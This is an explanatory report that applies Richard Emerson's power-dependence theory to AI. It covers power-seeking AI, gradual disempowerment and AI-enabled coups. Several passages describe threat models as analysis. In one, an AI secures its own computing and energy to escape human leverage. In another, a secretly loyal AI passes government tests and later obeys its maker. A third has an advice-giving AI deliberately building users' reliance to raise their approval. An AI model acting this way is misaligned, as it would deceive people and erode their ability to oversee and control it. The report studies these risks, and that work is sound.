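# Emerson's power-dependence theory and human leverage in an AI-automated world

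## Emerson's 1962 theory: power as the other party's dependence

The American sociologist Richard Emerson set out power-dependence theory in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). Its central claim is that one party's power over another equals the other party's dependence on it. A lender has power over a house builder to the extent that the builder wants a loan and would find it hard to get one elsewhere. The builder also has power over the lender, to the extent that the lender needs the builder's business. Sociologists have since applied the theory to families, workplaces and dealings between organisations.

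Progress in artificial intelligence gives Emerson's theory a new use, which is to work out what power people would keep if states and firms stopped needing their work. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that democracy ultimately rests on the economy's need for the population as a whole, and that its implicit social contract may stop working if people lose this leverage. Leverage here means the power people have over a state, a firm or an AI system because it needs something from them. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, adds a second source of bargaining strength, the losses people could impose on an AI if bargaining failed. Emerson's paper explains why supplying what another party needs should give anyone power.

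### Dependence and power defined

Emerson began by criticizing sociologists for treating power as an attribute of a person or group. They asked who held power in a community, ranked people by some criterion and called the ranking the power structure. Emerson argued that "X has power" is empty unless one specifies over whom, because someone who dominates one person may be subservient to another. Power relations often cannot be ranked, since X may dominate Y, and Y dominate Z, without X dominating Z.

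Emerson concluded from this that wealth, skill and personal traits have no place in a general theory of power, because each may matter a great deal in one relation and not at all in the next. His theory describes the relation between parties, which he called actors. Actors can be persons or groups, so the same terms can cover two children, a workforce and its employer, or a population and its state. Pratto (2015), in *On power and empowerment*, rejects this relational view but describes it as the predominant one in psychology.

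In Emerson's definition, actor A depends on actor B when B's actions help A achieve goals, including rewards that A gets from the relation without consciously seeking them. Dependence rises with how much A wants those goals, which Emerson calls motivational investment, and falls with their availability outside the relation. Availability takes into account the drawbacks of the alternative. A second job offer makes an employee less dependent on the present employer, but a long commute to the new job would reduce that effect.

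Emerson noticed that the two variables closely resemble demand and supply, but he kept his own terms because they also apply where there are no prices. A child who loves to play and knows only one other child depends on that child in the same sense that a builder depends on the only lender in town.

Emerson defines the power of A over B as the amount of resistance in B that A could potentially overcome. This power shows only when A makes a demand that B would rather refuse, so a long period without such demands is no evidence that neither party has power over the other. Power can also extend beyond the matter that gave rise to it. For example, a person who depends on someone for love and respect may follow them into crime.

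Emerson joined the two definitions in a pair of equations:

Pab = Dba

Pba = Dab

The first line means that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A, and the second means that B's power over A equals A's dependence on B. We can assess A's power over B by looking at what B wants and where else B could get it.

Emerson called the equality his premise. It is a substantive claim because an observer can study B's wants and alternatives separately from B's compliance, and could in principle find that they don't match. Emerson wrote that dependence is "directly proportional" to motivational investment and "inversely proportional" to availability, but he committed himself only to the direction of each effect and left the precise joint function to empirical research. We can therefore conclude that A's power over B falls when B finds another supplier, but not by how much.

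The sociologist Peter Blau came closer to a measure of dependence in *Exchange and Power in Social Life* (1964). He made dependence on a supplier a function of the difference in value between what the supplier provides and the next best alternative. By this definition, an employer can use up its power. Workers who much prefer their present job have to accept a pay cut, but the cut makes the job less attractive compared with other jobs and so reduces the employer's power. Blau also listed coercion as a separate way of getting what one needs, whereas Emerson thought his notion of dependence was broad enough to cover most or all forms of power.

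### Balance, cohesion and cost reduction

Emerson argued that power does not cancel out when A and B depend on each other equally. He compared two casual friends with Leopold and Loeb, the students who murdered a boy together in Chicago in 1924. Both relations may be balanced, but Leopold and Loeb had far more power over each other than casual friends do.

Two quantities distinguish such cases. Power advantage is Pab minus Pba, and can be positive or negative. Cohesion is the average of the two dependences, Dab and Dba. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two casual friends each depend on the other to degree 1, and that Leopold and Loeb each depended on the other to degree 9. The power advantage is zero in both pairs, but cohesion is 1 for the friends and 9 for the murderers.

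Blau disagreed, and held that mutual influence of equal strength indicates a lack of power. Part of the disagreement is about the word, since Blau used "power" for what remains after subtracting the restraints that the other side can impose, which is close to Emerson's power advantage. But a single net figure loses information. It is the same for an employer and a worker who could each easily leave as for a pair who would each be ruined by a break, yet only the second pair have much leverage over each other. *Resource Dependence Theory*, a meta-analysis of research on organisations, records a similar criticism, that earlier work in the field had merged the difference between two organisations' dependences with their sum.

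Emerson argues that unbalanced relations are unstable because the stronger party is encouraged to use its advantage, and the weaker party then looks for relief. In his dated example, a girl with a puritanical upbringing wants desperately to date, and a young man takes her out occasionally while seeing other girls as well. He makes sexual advances that go against her values. She might revise her moral views so that giving in troubles her less, or she might give up on dating and put her hopes in a career.

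If she revises her views, Emerson would call the change cost reduction, in which the weaker party learns to mind the demands less. The young man keeps the same advantage, and she remains vulnerable to his next demand. If she turns to a career, she needs him less, which changes the relation itself. Emerson used the word "balancing" only for changes of this second kind.

Emerson's examples of cost reduction include a child's adoption of its parents' rules, a factory's search for cheaper methods of production, and the submissiveness of low castes, whose members may come to feel no pain at the loss of freedom. Cost reduction also occurs in balanced relations and tends to make them deeper and steadier. It makes contentment a poor guide to power, because people who have stopped objecting to a demand may have escaped the other party's power or may only have stopped minding it.

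### The four balancing operations

A balancing operation reduces a power advantage by changing somebody's wants or alternatives. Either the weaker party's dependence has to fall or the stronger party's has to rise, and each dependence has two variables, which makes exactly four operations. With A as the stronger party and B as the weaker, they are:

1. Withdrawal: B comes to care less about what A controls.
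2. New alternatives: B finds other sources of it.
3. Status-giving: A comes to care more about what B controls.
4. Coalition: A loses its alternatives to B.

Emerson illustrated the scheme with children at play. A and B equally enjoy playing together and have no other playmates, so their relation is balanced, and they are likely to develop rules such as taking turns. Then a third child, C, moves into the neighbourhood and gets to know A but not B. A now has someone else to play with, so A depends less on B. Emerson expected A to gradually become dominant and B to say yes to A more often, even if none of the children understood what was happening.

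B wants to play as much as before and still has nobody else to play with, so B's dependence on A is unchanged and, by Emerson's equations, so is A's power over B. Only B's power over A has shrunk. A party can thus come under another's domination simply because the other has found a substitute, even though nobody has taken anything from it and it has as much to offer as ever.

A's demands might wear B down until B loses interest in play. Emerson thought this kind of withdrawal was likely when circumstances block the other three operations. Withdrawal reduces A's power, but B gives up what B originally wanted.

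B might also look for new friends. C, who also knows only A, is ready for other friends too. If B and C befriend each other, all three relations balance. If they instead befriend other children, D and E, the chain of friendships grows longer and some of its links balance, but the chain as a whole does not. Emerson proposed that power networks, his name for two or more connected relations, tend to close, as this one does when B and C become friends. Home builders who all depend on one lender are likewise ready to welcome a new one.

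Status-giving makes the stronger child, A, more dependent on the weaker one, B. B might admire A's skill at games until A comes to want that admiration. Adults give status in ways that range from flattery to higher pay. Emerson noted that prestige is especially common because many people value it highly and the giver loses little by granting it.

Coalition differs from the friendship between B and C, which lowers A's power by giving each of them an alternative to A. In a coalition, B and C deal with A as a single party. A can no longer turn to C when B refuses, so the power of B and C rises. This works only if B and C can enjoy A's rewards jointly. Emerson read Marx's call to the workers of the world as an appeal to form this kind of coalition, and gave the collectivisation of labour as a historical example.

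Blau observed that a large employer depends on its labour force but hardly at all on any single employee. Because it can do without each of them, it keeps its power over all of them unless they act together. Mohseni proves a similar result in a model of bargaining between humans and AI. If the AI can buy an input it needs from any of several identical human groups, the groups undercut one another, and each gets only what it would have had without an agreement, however badly the AI needs the input. A coalition that jointly controls the input can avoid this, but it removes only the alternatives it includes. If all the children on one street united against A, they could still gain nothing if A then met someone from the next street.

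Emerson wrote that which of the four operations occurs depends on the conditions of the concrete case, and he did not promise that any would succeed. Blau found the emphasis on balancing unfortunate because it drew attention away from imbalance. He described how powerful parties protect their position by barring access to rival suppliers, opposing unions that would restrict competition for jobs, and spreading values that make people want what the powerful offer. Each is an attempt to block one of Emerson's operations. According to the encyclopedia article *Social Exchange Theory*, Emerson's later work covered collusion among powerful parties and alliances between the powerful and some of the weak, neither of which restores balance. The tendency towards balance is best understood as one pressure on the relation, which other pressures may outweigh.

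### Status and authority in groups

A group that acts as one can be in a power-dependence relation with each of its members. Emerson illustrated this with hypothetical numbers for a group of five. He assumed that all five start with the same motivational investment, and that members whom this group values highly are valued in other groups too. Under these assumptions, the group depends heavily on its most valued members, who depend on it least because they have the best alternatives.

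| Member | Group's dependence on member | Member's dependence at the start | After status-giving | After withdrawal | Group's power advantage at the start | After status-giving | After withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| E | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

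The group's power advantage over a member is the member's dependence on the group minus the group's dependence on the member. For A that is 1 minus 5, or −4. This is dangerous for the group because its least dependent members are the first to leave, and they are also the ones it needs most. So the group gives A and B status. As they come to want it, their dependence rises to 5 and 4, which gives the group enough power to keep them. D and E still need the group more than it needs them. In time they withdraw some of their investment, and their dependence falls to 2 and 1. Emerson expected this last stage only in groups with very low turnover. Where newcomers keep arriving at the bottom, the striving for status may never end.

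All five power advantages end at zero, but cohesion, the average of the two dependences, ends at different levels. It starts at 3 for every member and ends at 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 for A to E. E reaches balance by wanting less, while E's power over the group, which equals the group's dependence on E, stays at 1. A relation can therefore become balanced in Emerson's sense without the weaker party gaining any power.

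The table doesn't explain why the group needs A so much more than E. Emerson thought the decisive factor was scarcity. A baseball team may value its pitcher more than its centre fielder because good pitchers are harder to find, and a society may rank physicists above plumbers because physicists are harder to replace. Over time, he suggested, how scarce a role seems shapes the values by which people judge its importance. If he was right, a role that becomes easy to fill can lose status even if the work is as useful as before. The table's arithmetic is not evidence for this, but Emerson reported two experiments on parts of the theory, and other researchers later studied it in the laboratory.

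Emerson described authority as power that a coalition both supports and limits. Members of a group make some demands of everyone, which he called group norms, and others only of people in certain positions, which he called role-prescriptions. Whoever enforces either kind of demand has the support of the rest of the group. A dean can force a faculty member to turn in grades on time because the other members of the faculty join in the demand. If the dean used sanctions to make the same person polish the dean's private car, the coalition would immediately re-form to support the faculty member against the dean.

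Emerson took legitimation to be a special case of coalition for this reason. The group commissions an office holder to use power in certain channels, and obliges them to do so. The sociologist C. Wright Mills had described legitimation from the ruler's side, saying that those in authority try to tie their rule to moral symbols people already believe in. Emerson answered that the process is fundamentally the same from the ruler's side or the group's, since appealing to these symbols also mobilises collective support against challengers.

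In Emerson's equations, the faculty's power over the dean equals the dean's dependence on the faculty. This suggests that a faculty coalition against washing the dean's car could form at any time but would have power only while its members had something to withhold. A dean who could run the college without them would have much less reason to ask only for grades.

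## How arguments about power-seeking AI define power

Emerson defines power as a relation between two parties, one of whom depends on the other, but the best-known arguments that AI systems will seek power start from a definition that needs only one party. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) argues that AI systems able to plan and to understand their situation would have reasons to gain and keep power, because power would help them achieve whatever objectives they had. The idea that some means serve almost any goal is called instrumental convergence. Carlsmith estimated a chance of about 5% that power-seeking AI would destroy humanity's long-term potential by 2070, and raised the estimate to more than 10% in 2022.

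### Power to in the best-known arguments

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, quotes Carlsmith's definition of power as roughly whatever "helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of objectives", such as money. Bales classes this as "power to", the ability to achieve one's own goals, rather than "power over" someone else.

Carlsmith's argument, however, ends with AI systems holding power over humans, and Bales shows that this step needs defending. If one party dominates another, the other necessarily loses out. But a researcher who finds a cure for cancer gains the power to do something new, and so do the patients. We therefore can't infer that people will lose power merely because AI systems will gain some.

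Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave power to a mathematical form. In their model an agent moves between states of its environment and collects a reward in each. Its power in a state is the average, over many possible sets of rewards, of the best result it could achieve from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and E is the average over possible rewards. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. Subtracting R(s) leaves out what the agent can no longer influence, and the fraction keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

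An agent with more outcomes to choose from can expect a better one on average. Suppose the value of each outcome is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent that can reach only one outcome gets 0.50 on average. With n outcomes, the chance that all of them fall below x is xⁿ, so the best one averages n/(n + 1), which is 0.67 for two outcomes and 0.75 for three. Permanently shutting an agent down leaves it with one outcome. Turner and colleagues proved that in many environments where shutdown is possible, most sets of rewards make it best for the agent to keep its options open.

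The calculation of an agent's power does not include a second party. An agent that can get through a door has the same power whether the door is unlocked or a frightened guard opens it.

### Where dependence gives a different answer

Suppose a hospital has let its radiologists go and uses an AI system to read its scans, and it could not replace the system for months. The system can only read a scan or refuse to, and these two outcomes give it a power of 0.67. A program that could steer a board game to any of 99 endings would score 0.99. By Emerson's definition, the hospital's system has a great deal of power because the hospital depends on it, while the game program has almost none over anyone because nobody would miss it.

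The hospital's system has this power only if it can withhold its work. If it always obeys its supplier, the hospital depends on the supplier, and the supplier has the power. A system that could refuse might also win concessions, which Turner and colleagues would count as further outcomes within its reach. Both definitions would then attribute power to the system, but only Emerson's explains the concessions by the hospital's need, and so implies that they would shrink if the hospital hired radiologists again.

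Suppose an AI system runs in data centres that people own and maintain. To use invented numbers, people's dependence on the system is 6 and its dependence on them is 4, so its power advantage is 2. The system then secures its own computing and energy. Its "power to" rises, because it can now pursue goals for which people would have refused it the means. Its dependence on people falls to 0, and so does their power over it. Its power advantage therefore rises to 6, although people depend on it as much as before.

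In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) want to use this kind of dependence while it lasts. They argue that AI agents need resources whatever their goals and cannot run without computing power, so controlling an agent's computing power gives leverage over what it does. This works even if the agent does not fear shutdown, as long as it recognises that being shut down would make it fail at its task. They propose that the law should eventually require AI agents to act through "algorithmic corporations", which people would own and AI systems would run. The corporations would hold the agents' money and computing power, which the law could confiscate if the agents did harm.

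Arbel and colleagues build on instrumental convergence. If computing is useful for almost any goal, an AI has a reason to seek it. In Emerson's theory, that usefulness also makes the AI dependent on whoever supplies the computing. An AI that looks for its own supply is seeking a new alternative to that supplier, which is one of Emerson's four balancing operations.

But people have less leverage over the agent if it can easily get computing power elsewhere, perhaps from a supplier abroad or another AI. Arbel and colleagues expect that some businesses would prefer not to know whom they are dealing with, which is one of their reasons for wanting a legal mandate. A mandate would work like Emerson's coalition, but it too would remove only the alternatives it covers.

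### Force and threats

The main objection to defining power as dependence is that force does not seem to require dependence. An AI that controlled weapons might make people obey even if they wanted nothing from it.

Emerson claims in a footnote that dependence covers most or all forms of power. The footnote is about the psychologists John French and Bertram Raven, who had listed five bases of power in 1959: reward, coercion, legitimacy, expertise and the wish to be like someone. Of the five, coercion is the hardest to describe as a form of dependence.

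Emerson's theory covers threats if we read a threat as making the victim depend on the other party's restraint. Power is then still determined by what the victim wants and what alternatives they have. Someone facing a robber wants to stay unhurt, and the robber controls whether they do. They depend on the robber less if they can run away or care little about being hurt.

Because this reading counts threats as a source of power, it no longer lets us infer from a party's power that the party contributes anything. A hospital depends on its AI because the AI does something useful, whereas a robber makes a victim dependent by drawing a gun.

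People whose work became worthless to an AI might also still have leverage through the damage they could do, the second source of bargaining strength that Mohseni identified. Bales imagines AI systems leaving Earth to humans because humans have weapons that would survive a first attack.

Emerson's theory doesn't cover taking or destroying when the stronger party doesn't seek compliance. A burglar in an empty house, for example, demands nothing of the owner. Bales discusses Eliezer Yudkowsky's suggestion that an AI with insatiable goals might use the atoms in human bodies for something else. Such an AI would not need people to comply, and its ability to do this is "power to". Dependence matters here only as a possible restraint on the AI. Bales notes that if humans are of no value to an AI, it has one less reason to avoid harming them.

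Bales also doubts that force would be an AI's best method. People would resist, with help from whatever AI systems they still controlled, and trade might get the AI what it wanted at less risk. Bales cites Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008), who found that trade between two countries lowers the risk of war between them, while trade with many countries can raise that risk by making each country less dependent on peace with any one partner. Emerson's theory would predict this, since new trading partners are alternatives.

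Being needed can also be dangerous. Bales argues that an AI would have a motive to control people only if it were strong enough to do so and still had something to gain from their labour or to fear from their interference. By Emerson's equations, people have power over an AI that needs their labour. But that need also gives the AI a reason to control them. Whether being needed protects people depends largely on whether the AI can get their labour more easily by paying for it or by force.

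### Which harms each definition captures

Bales distinguishes three ways people could lose power to AI. One is domination, in which AI systems have illegitimate power over people. A basketball coach who decides how a willing team trains has power over the players but does not dominate them. People's dependence on an AI helps to explain when it could dominate them, but does not settle whether its power is legitimate.

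Incapacitation is the loss of people's ability to build good lives for themselves. An AI could cause it without giving anyone an order, just by acquiring so much land and energy that too little was left for people. "Power to" describes this harm better than dependence does, because dependence captures only one form of it, in which people rely on an AI for food or housing that it can cut off.

The last of the three, disenfranchisement, is humanity's loss of influence over the direction of civilisation. In one of Bales's scenarios, humans keep most of Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. People might live well and take no orders, yet have no say in most of what happened. In terms of dependence, they would have no say because the AI systems would need nothing from them. If people also needed nothing from the AI systems, Emerson would have to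 call the relation balanced, even though people had no influence.

People also use the word "power" to mean command over others, bargaining strength or the ability to get a result, and a person can have one without another. Foreign envoys made a show of submission to the Yongle emperor, who ruled China from 1402 to 1424, but often went home with gifts worth more than those they had brought. Emerson's theory suggests that this happened because the emperor wanted the display of submission and so depended on the envoys for it.

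Emerson's theory is less useful for describing power as the ability to get a result. In 1774 the English farmer Benjamin Jesty deliberately infected his wife and children with cowpox to protect them from smallpox, which killed the king of France that year. Jesty had an ability that the king lacked, but hardly anyone wanted it from him, so a measure of dependence would have missed it. Such a measure would also miss an AI's ability to make a new vaccine or a new disease until somebody wanted the vaccine or feared the disease.

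### Dependence in recent work on AI

Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, apply Emerson's 1962 paper directly to AI assistants. An assistant can keep a full record of its dealings with a user, who forgets most of them. As users rely more on the assistant to remember things for them, they come to depend on it and on the firm behind it. If they can't take the record with them, switching assistants means starting again. Dorri and Zwick recommend rights to move these records between providers, which in Emerson's scheme would give users new alternatives. Their account consists of hypotheses they have not yet tested.

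Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an AI that can only give advice. In each round a person follows the advice with probability ε, and otherwise acts as they would have done anyway. Reliance then changes according to

next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

where δ is the rate at which reliance fades and η is how strongly the AI's message builds it. With no fading and η at 0.1, reliance that starts at zero rises to 0.10, 0.19 and 0.27 over three rounds.

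Oberman measures the person's power and the AI's power separately. The person's power is what they can still guarantee themselves whatever the AI advises, and the AI's power is how far it can move events from the course they would have taken without it. If the AI could recommend anything the person might do, relying on it more never raises the person's power and never lowers the AI's.

Oberman then supposes that the AI's reward is the user's approval, and that users who rely on it more approve of it more. Messages that build reliance lower approval slightly now but raise it later. In one worked example, the AI's best strategy is to build reliance in sessions of 16 rounds but never in sessions of 15. The AI depends on the user's approval, which gives the user some power over it in Emerson's sense and also gives the AI a reason to build reliance.

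Reliance in this model differs slightly from Emerson's dependence, since a person might follow advice out of habit even when they could easily get equally good advice elsewhere. Oberman's main reference list does not include Emerson, and neither Bales nor Thorstad, a critic of the power-seeking argument, cites him. The comparisons between their work and his theory are this report's.

### Whether AI systems would seek power

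In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) treats power as the ability to influence outcomes and partly supports the claim that it is useful for most goals. Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly generated goals will probably prefer a position that offers everything another does and more. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking by power could predict what such agents would choose in every case. The prediction that agents will seek power is strongest for those with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

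Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the usefulness of power isn't enough to support the argument for catastrophe, which requires AI systems that would pursue power even at the cost of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it. Thorstad finds that neither the leading informal argument nor Turner and colleagues' theorem establishes that AI systems would pursue power at that cost.

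Thorstad also questions the counting of options. Suppose designers replaced shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which an agent could do nothing but count sheep forever. If the network were large enough, the theorem would imply that most sets of rewards favour going there. If we reply that a sensible agent would see these states as nearly the same, we can't then rely on counting states to show that it would avoid shutdown.

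Dependence avoids this problem because Emerson counted only alternatives that serve a party's goals. A thousand ways of counting sheep don't make an agent with other goals any less dependent. But measuring an agent's dependence requires knowing its goals, and the theorem was appealing because it seemed to require so little knowledge of them.

Defining power by dependence also splits the claim that AI will seek power into two claims, that it will try to depend less on people and that it will try to make people depend more on it. An AI that adds its own energy supply to the one it gets from people keeps its old options and gains new ones, so Tarsney's result gives it a reason to depend less on people. The result provides no such general reason for the AI to increase people's dependence on it. Tarsney leaves open when agents that seek power would also try to disempower others.

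Thorstad's main doubt applies under either definition, since it concerns how far an AI would go for the sake of power. But people can lose leverage even if no AI seeks power. When the hospital dismissed its radiologists, it stopped depending on them, so they lost their power over it, even if the system that replaced them had no goals of its own.

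## The argument that automation removes people's leverage

The hospital's radiologists lost their leverage even though no AI had tried to take it from them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that nearly everyone could lose influence in the same way, step by step and without a sudden takeover, as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state. They think the loss could become permanent and could even end in human extinction.

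### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies and governments give people a fair amount of what they want, although nothing guarantees it. People influence these institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because no economy or government has been able to run without human work and thought. A government that let its people starve would soon run short of workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think we easily overlook this unintended influence because we have never seen a society without it.

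AI could provide an alternative to human work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic and left the rest to people, but AI might eventually do the rest too. Institutions would then need people less, and people would lose the influence that came from being needed. They would also have less deliberate influence through strikes and spending, because a strike does little harm to an employer that can run on AI, and most people have money to spend only because they can earn it.

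The same reasoning applies to culture. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out with them, but AI systems could go on spreading it.

Competition makes it hard for firms and states to avoid automating. A firm that insists on human decisions may lose business to one that lets AI decide faster, and a state that relies on human soldiers and officials may fall behind its rivals. Employers must also pay social security contributions and meet safety standards for human workers, but face few such costs for AI. Expecting automation can also speed it up, because if people think AI will soon do a job, fewer of them train for it, and the shortage of trained people makes AI more necessary.

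Losses in one area can spread to others, since companies that profit from automation can spend the money on lobbying. Using one institution to repair another may also just move the problem. Suppose a state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People can still buy things, but they now depend for income on a state that no longer relies on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the state would gain economic leverage over its citizens.

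### Taxes, security forces and law

Governments that depend on taxes from people's work have a reason to educate those people and keep them productive. If most revenue came from AI companies, this reason would largely disappear. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded this way to a rentier state, which depends mainly on outside income such as oil revenue.

Governments also depend on their soldiers and police. A government can't badly mistreat them, or the part of the population they come from, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Individual soldiers and police officers can also refuse orders. AI-controlled weapons could remove both restraints, and AI surveillance could let a government break up protests before they grew. People would then find it harder to revolt, which has been their last resort when other forms of influence failed.

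Laws also restrain the state because the people who write, interpret and enforce them use their own judgement. If AI took over this work, the state would need fewer people who might object to its actions. The law might also become too complicated for anyone to follow without AI. In Emerson's terms, these are separate changes, since the first makes the state depend less on people and the second makes people depend more on AI.

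Kulveit and colleagues draw their dependence argument from political history and do not cite Emerson. They rely on Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they depended on their citizens for taxes and soldiers, and on Margaret Levi, who studied rulers' need for willing taxpayers. They also cite Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani's work on rentier states. This literature is mostly about what states need from citizens. Emerson's equations also include what citizens need from the state, and they represent the two dependences separately.

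### A numerical illustration

Suppose a state and its citizens depend on each other equally, and give each side's dependence an invented value of 9. The citizens need the state's courts, roads and police, and the state needs the citizens' taxes, work and military service. AI then reduces the state's dependence on its citizens to 1.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| State's dependence on citizens, which equals their power over it | 9 | 1 |
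| Citizens' dependence on the state, which equals its power over them | 9 | 9 |
| State's power advantage | 0 | 8 |
| Cohesion | 9 | 5 |

Suppose the citizens want a new hospital, and the government's resistance to paying for it is 5. The citizens could overcome this before AI, when their power was 9, but not after it falls to 1. Suppose also that the government wants the citizens' farmland for data centres, and that their resistance to giving it up is 10. The government's power is just short of what it needs to take the land, both before and after AI.

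The state's advantage has therefore grown from 0 to 8, although its power over citizens has not increased. Its behaviour may still change a great deal, because citizens now have little power to make demands in return. The state could always have overcome a resistance of 8, but citizens could previously have responded with demands of their own.

Surveillance and automated force are a separate step, because a state could automate its offices without building autonomous weapons, or build them while it still needed taxpayers. If we treat threats as making people depend on the state's restraint, armed drones might raise the citizens' dependence from 9 to 12, and the government could then take the farmland. Limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons would therefore help protect people from force, but would not by themselves give the state a reason to build the hospital.

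### Domination or neglect

A state that no longer needs taxes or soldiers has less to demand of people, so it may have little use for a large power advantage over them. The fall in cohesion from 9 to 5 also suggests a looser relation, in which the state could lose little by letting its citizens go.

This makes neglect at least as natural a result as domination. In the milder scenarios of Kulveit and colleagues, people are richer than today but have little say in what the economy produces. In the worse ones, people can't afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, which can happen without anyone giving people orders.

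As a present-day comparison, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the AI research organisation Forethought, said in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that rich countries let people in poor countries starve, although preventing it would cost them little. Emerson's theory would lead us to expect this, because rich countries need very little from those people. But rich countries do send some aid, so dependence can't be the only reason governments help people.

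Domination remains likely where people still have something the state wants, such as land, or where they could disrupt its plans. A state that doesn't need people's labour has no reason to force them to work, but it may still want to prevent a revolt, either by repressing them or by keeping them content. Oil-rich autocracies have done both. The outcome therefore depends largely on what people could still disrupt and which response would be cheaper.

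### When a few people stay in control

Kulveit and colleagues think that power may pass to AI systems themselves. Other writers worry more that a few people will hold it.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that states and companies care about ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can affect who stays in power. Once AI brings in the money, the financial reason to care about people disappears. They name the problem after the resource curse, the tendency of resource-rich countries to neglect their citizens. They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, which can run out and still needs people to extract and guard it.

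A common objection is that we will always want people in some jobs, such as teaching. Drago and Laine reply that parents may well want human teachers, but a government with no use for educated workers would have no incentive to fund schools. In Emerson's terms, parents' desire for human teachers gives those teachers power over the parents, but over the government only if it needs something from the parents.

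Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, is about a ruler's dependence on supporters. Even dictators need soldiers to fight and officials to carry out orders. A leader with AI systems loyal only to that leader could seize power with very little human help, keep the economy running through a general strike, and later replace even the people who had supported the coup.

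In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs list the loss of this inner circle's influence separately from the loss of everyone else's. The distinction is useful because one can happen without the other. A dictator with a robot army might no longer need generals but still depend on farmers' taxes, which would leave the farmers some leverage.

The dictator would also depend on whoever made the robots. Forethought warns that the head of an AI company could build systems with a secret loyalty, which would pass a government's tests and later obey the company. Automation would then move the dictator's dependence from soldiers to a supplier. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several providers so that they depend less on any one of them.

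Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile for 80,000 Hours, combines coups with two other routes to concentrated power. Some people or companies might become rich enough to bypass existing institutions, and most people might lose the ability to understand what was happening in time to resist it. Hadshar stresses that large projects now need many willing people. Amazon, for example, takes 1.5 million people to run, so its managers have to offer terms those people will accept. AI would let a small group buy the work without persuading anybody.

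Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that it is not very important to distinguish between people and AI systems ending up in power. Emerson's theory supports this with respect to leverage, since a population that nobody needs has no leverage over a human ruler or an AI. But human rulers may still want things that an AI would not, such as other people's admiration, and this difference could matter when we look for remedies.

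### The balancing operations as remedies

Each of Emerson's four balancing operations suggests a way for people to respond.

The first is to need less. If the citizens in the illustration stopped caring about most of what the state provides, their dependence on it could fall from 9 to 1. The relation would be balanced, but their power over the state would remain only 1, so they still couldn't get their hospital. People also can't stop wanting food, and wanting little would not protect them from businesses that outbid them for land.

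People could find new alternatives by owning AI or other capital. Drago and Laine recommend spreading AI widely and building systems that serve individual users. A family that could live on the earnings of its own AI would need neither an employer nor state payments. If the state also needed what the family's AI produced, it would depend on the family, which could withhold that output.

How much it changes depends on what people own. Shares in an AI company might pay a good income but give no control over its machines. Owners also need somebody to enforce their property rights, and Kulveit and colleagues cite a warning by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that people might become too weak to preserve those rights. Owning valuable assets when a rapid change begins doesn't guarantee power at the end of it either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English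 landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

Status-giving would work if those in power wanted something that only people could give. A ruler might want human admirers, and governments want citizens to regard them as legitimate. But governments value legitimacy partly because it makes people obey willingly, and a government that could automate both work and enforcement would need willing obedience less. Rulers who simply enjoy applause could get it from a small court. Since admiration is easy to give, many people would offer it, and none of them could ask much in return. Ordinary people would gain real leverage only if rulers wanted the sincere approval of most of the population and could not manufacture it.

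Workers would normally respond by forming a coalition, but even a strike by every worker in the country would fail if employers could use AI to do the work instead.

*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes a coalition of people who produce new information, which AI companies need. Because information costs almost nothing to copy, competition pushes its price towards zero, and a journalist or researcher who bargains alone gets very little. Organisations representing many of them could negotiate over payment and how companies may use the material.

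Vincent and colleagues recognise that members would have to stop companies from getting the same material through other routes, and they want governments to make clear that such coalitions don't break competition law. This plan is more promising than an ordinary strike because AI can't replace the members' contribution just by doing their jobs. It would still fail if AI companies found a good substitute for new human material, and Vincent and colleagues note that some companies already try to train their models on the output of other companies' models.

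Governments could also take away the AI alternative by law. Kulveit and colleagues discuss requiring human oversight of critical decisions and restricting what AI systems may own. But the more a restriction costs companies, the more reason they have to evade it, and a country that restricts AI when others don't may fall behind them. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps.

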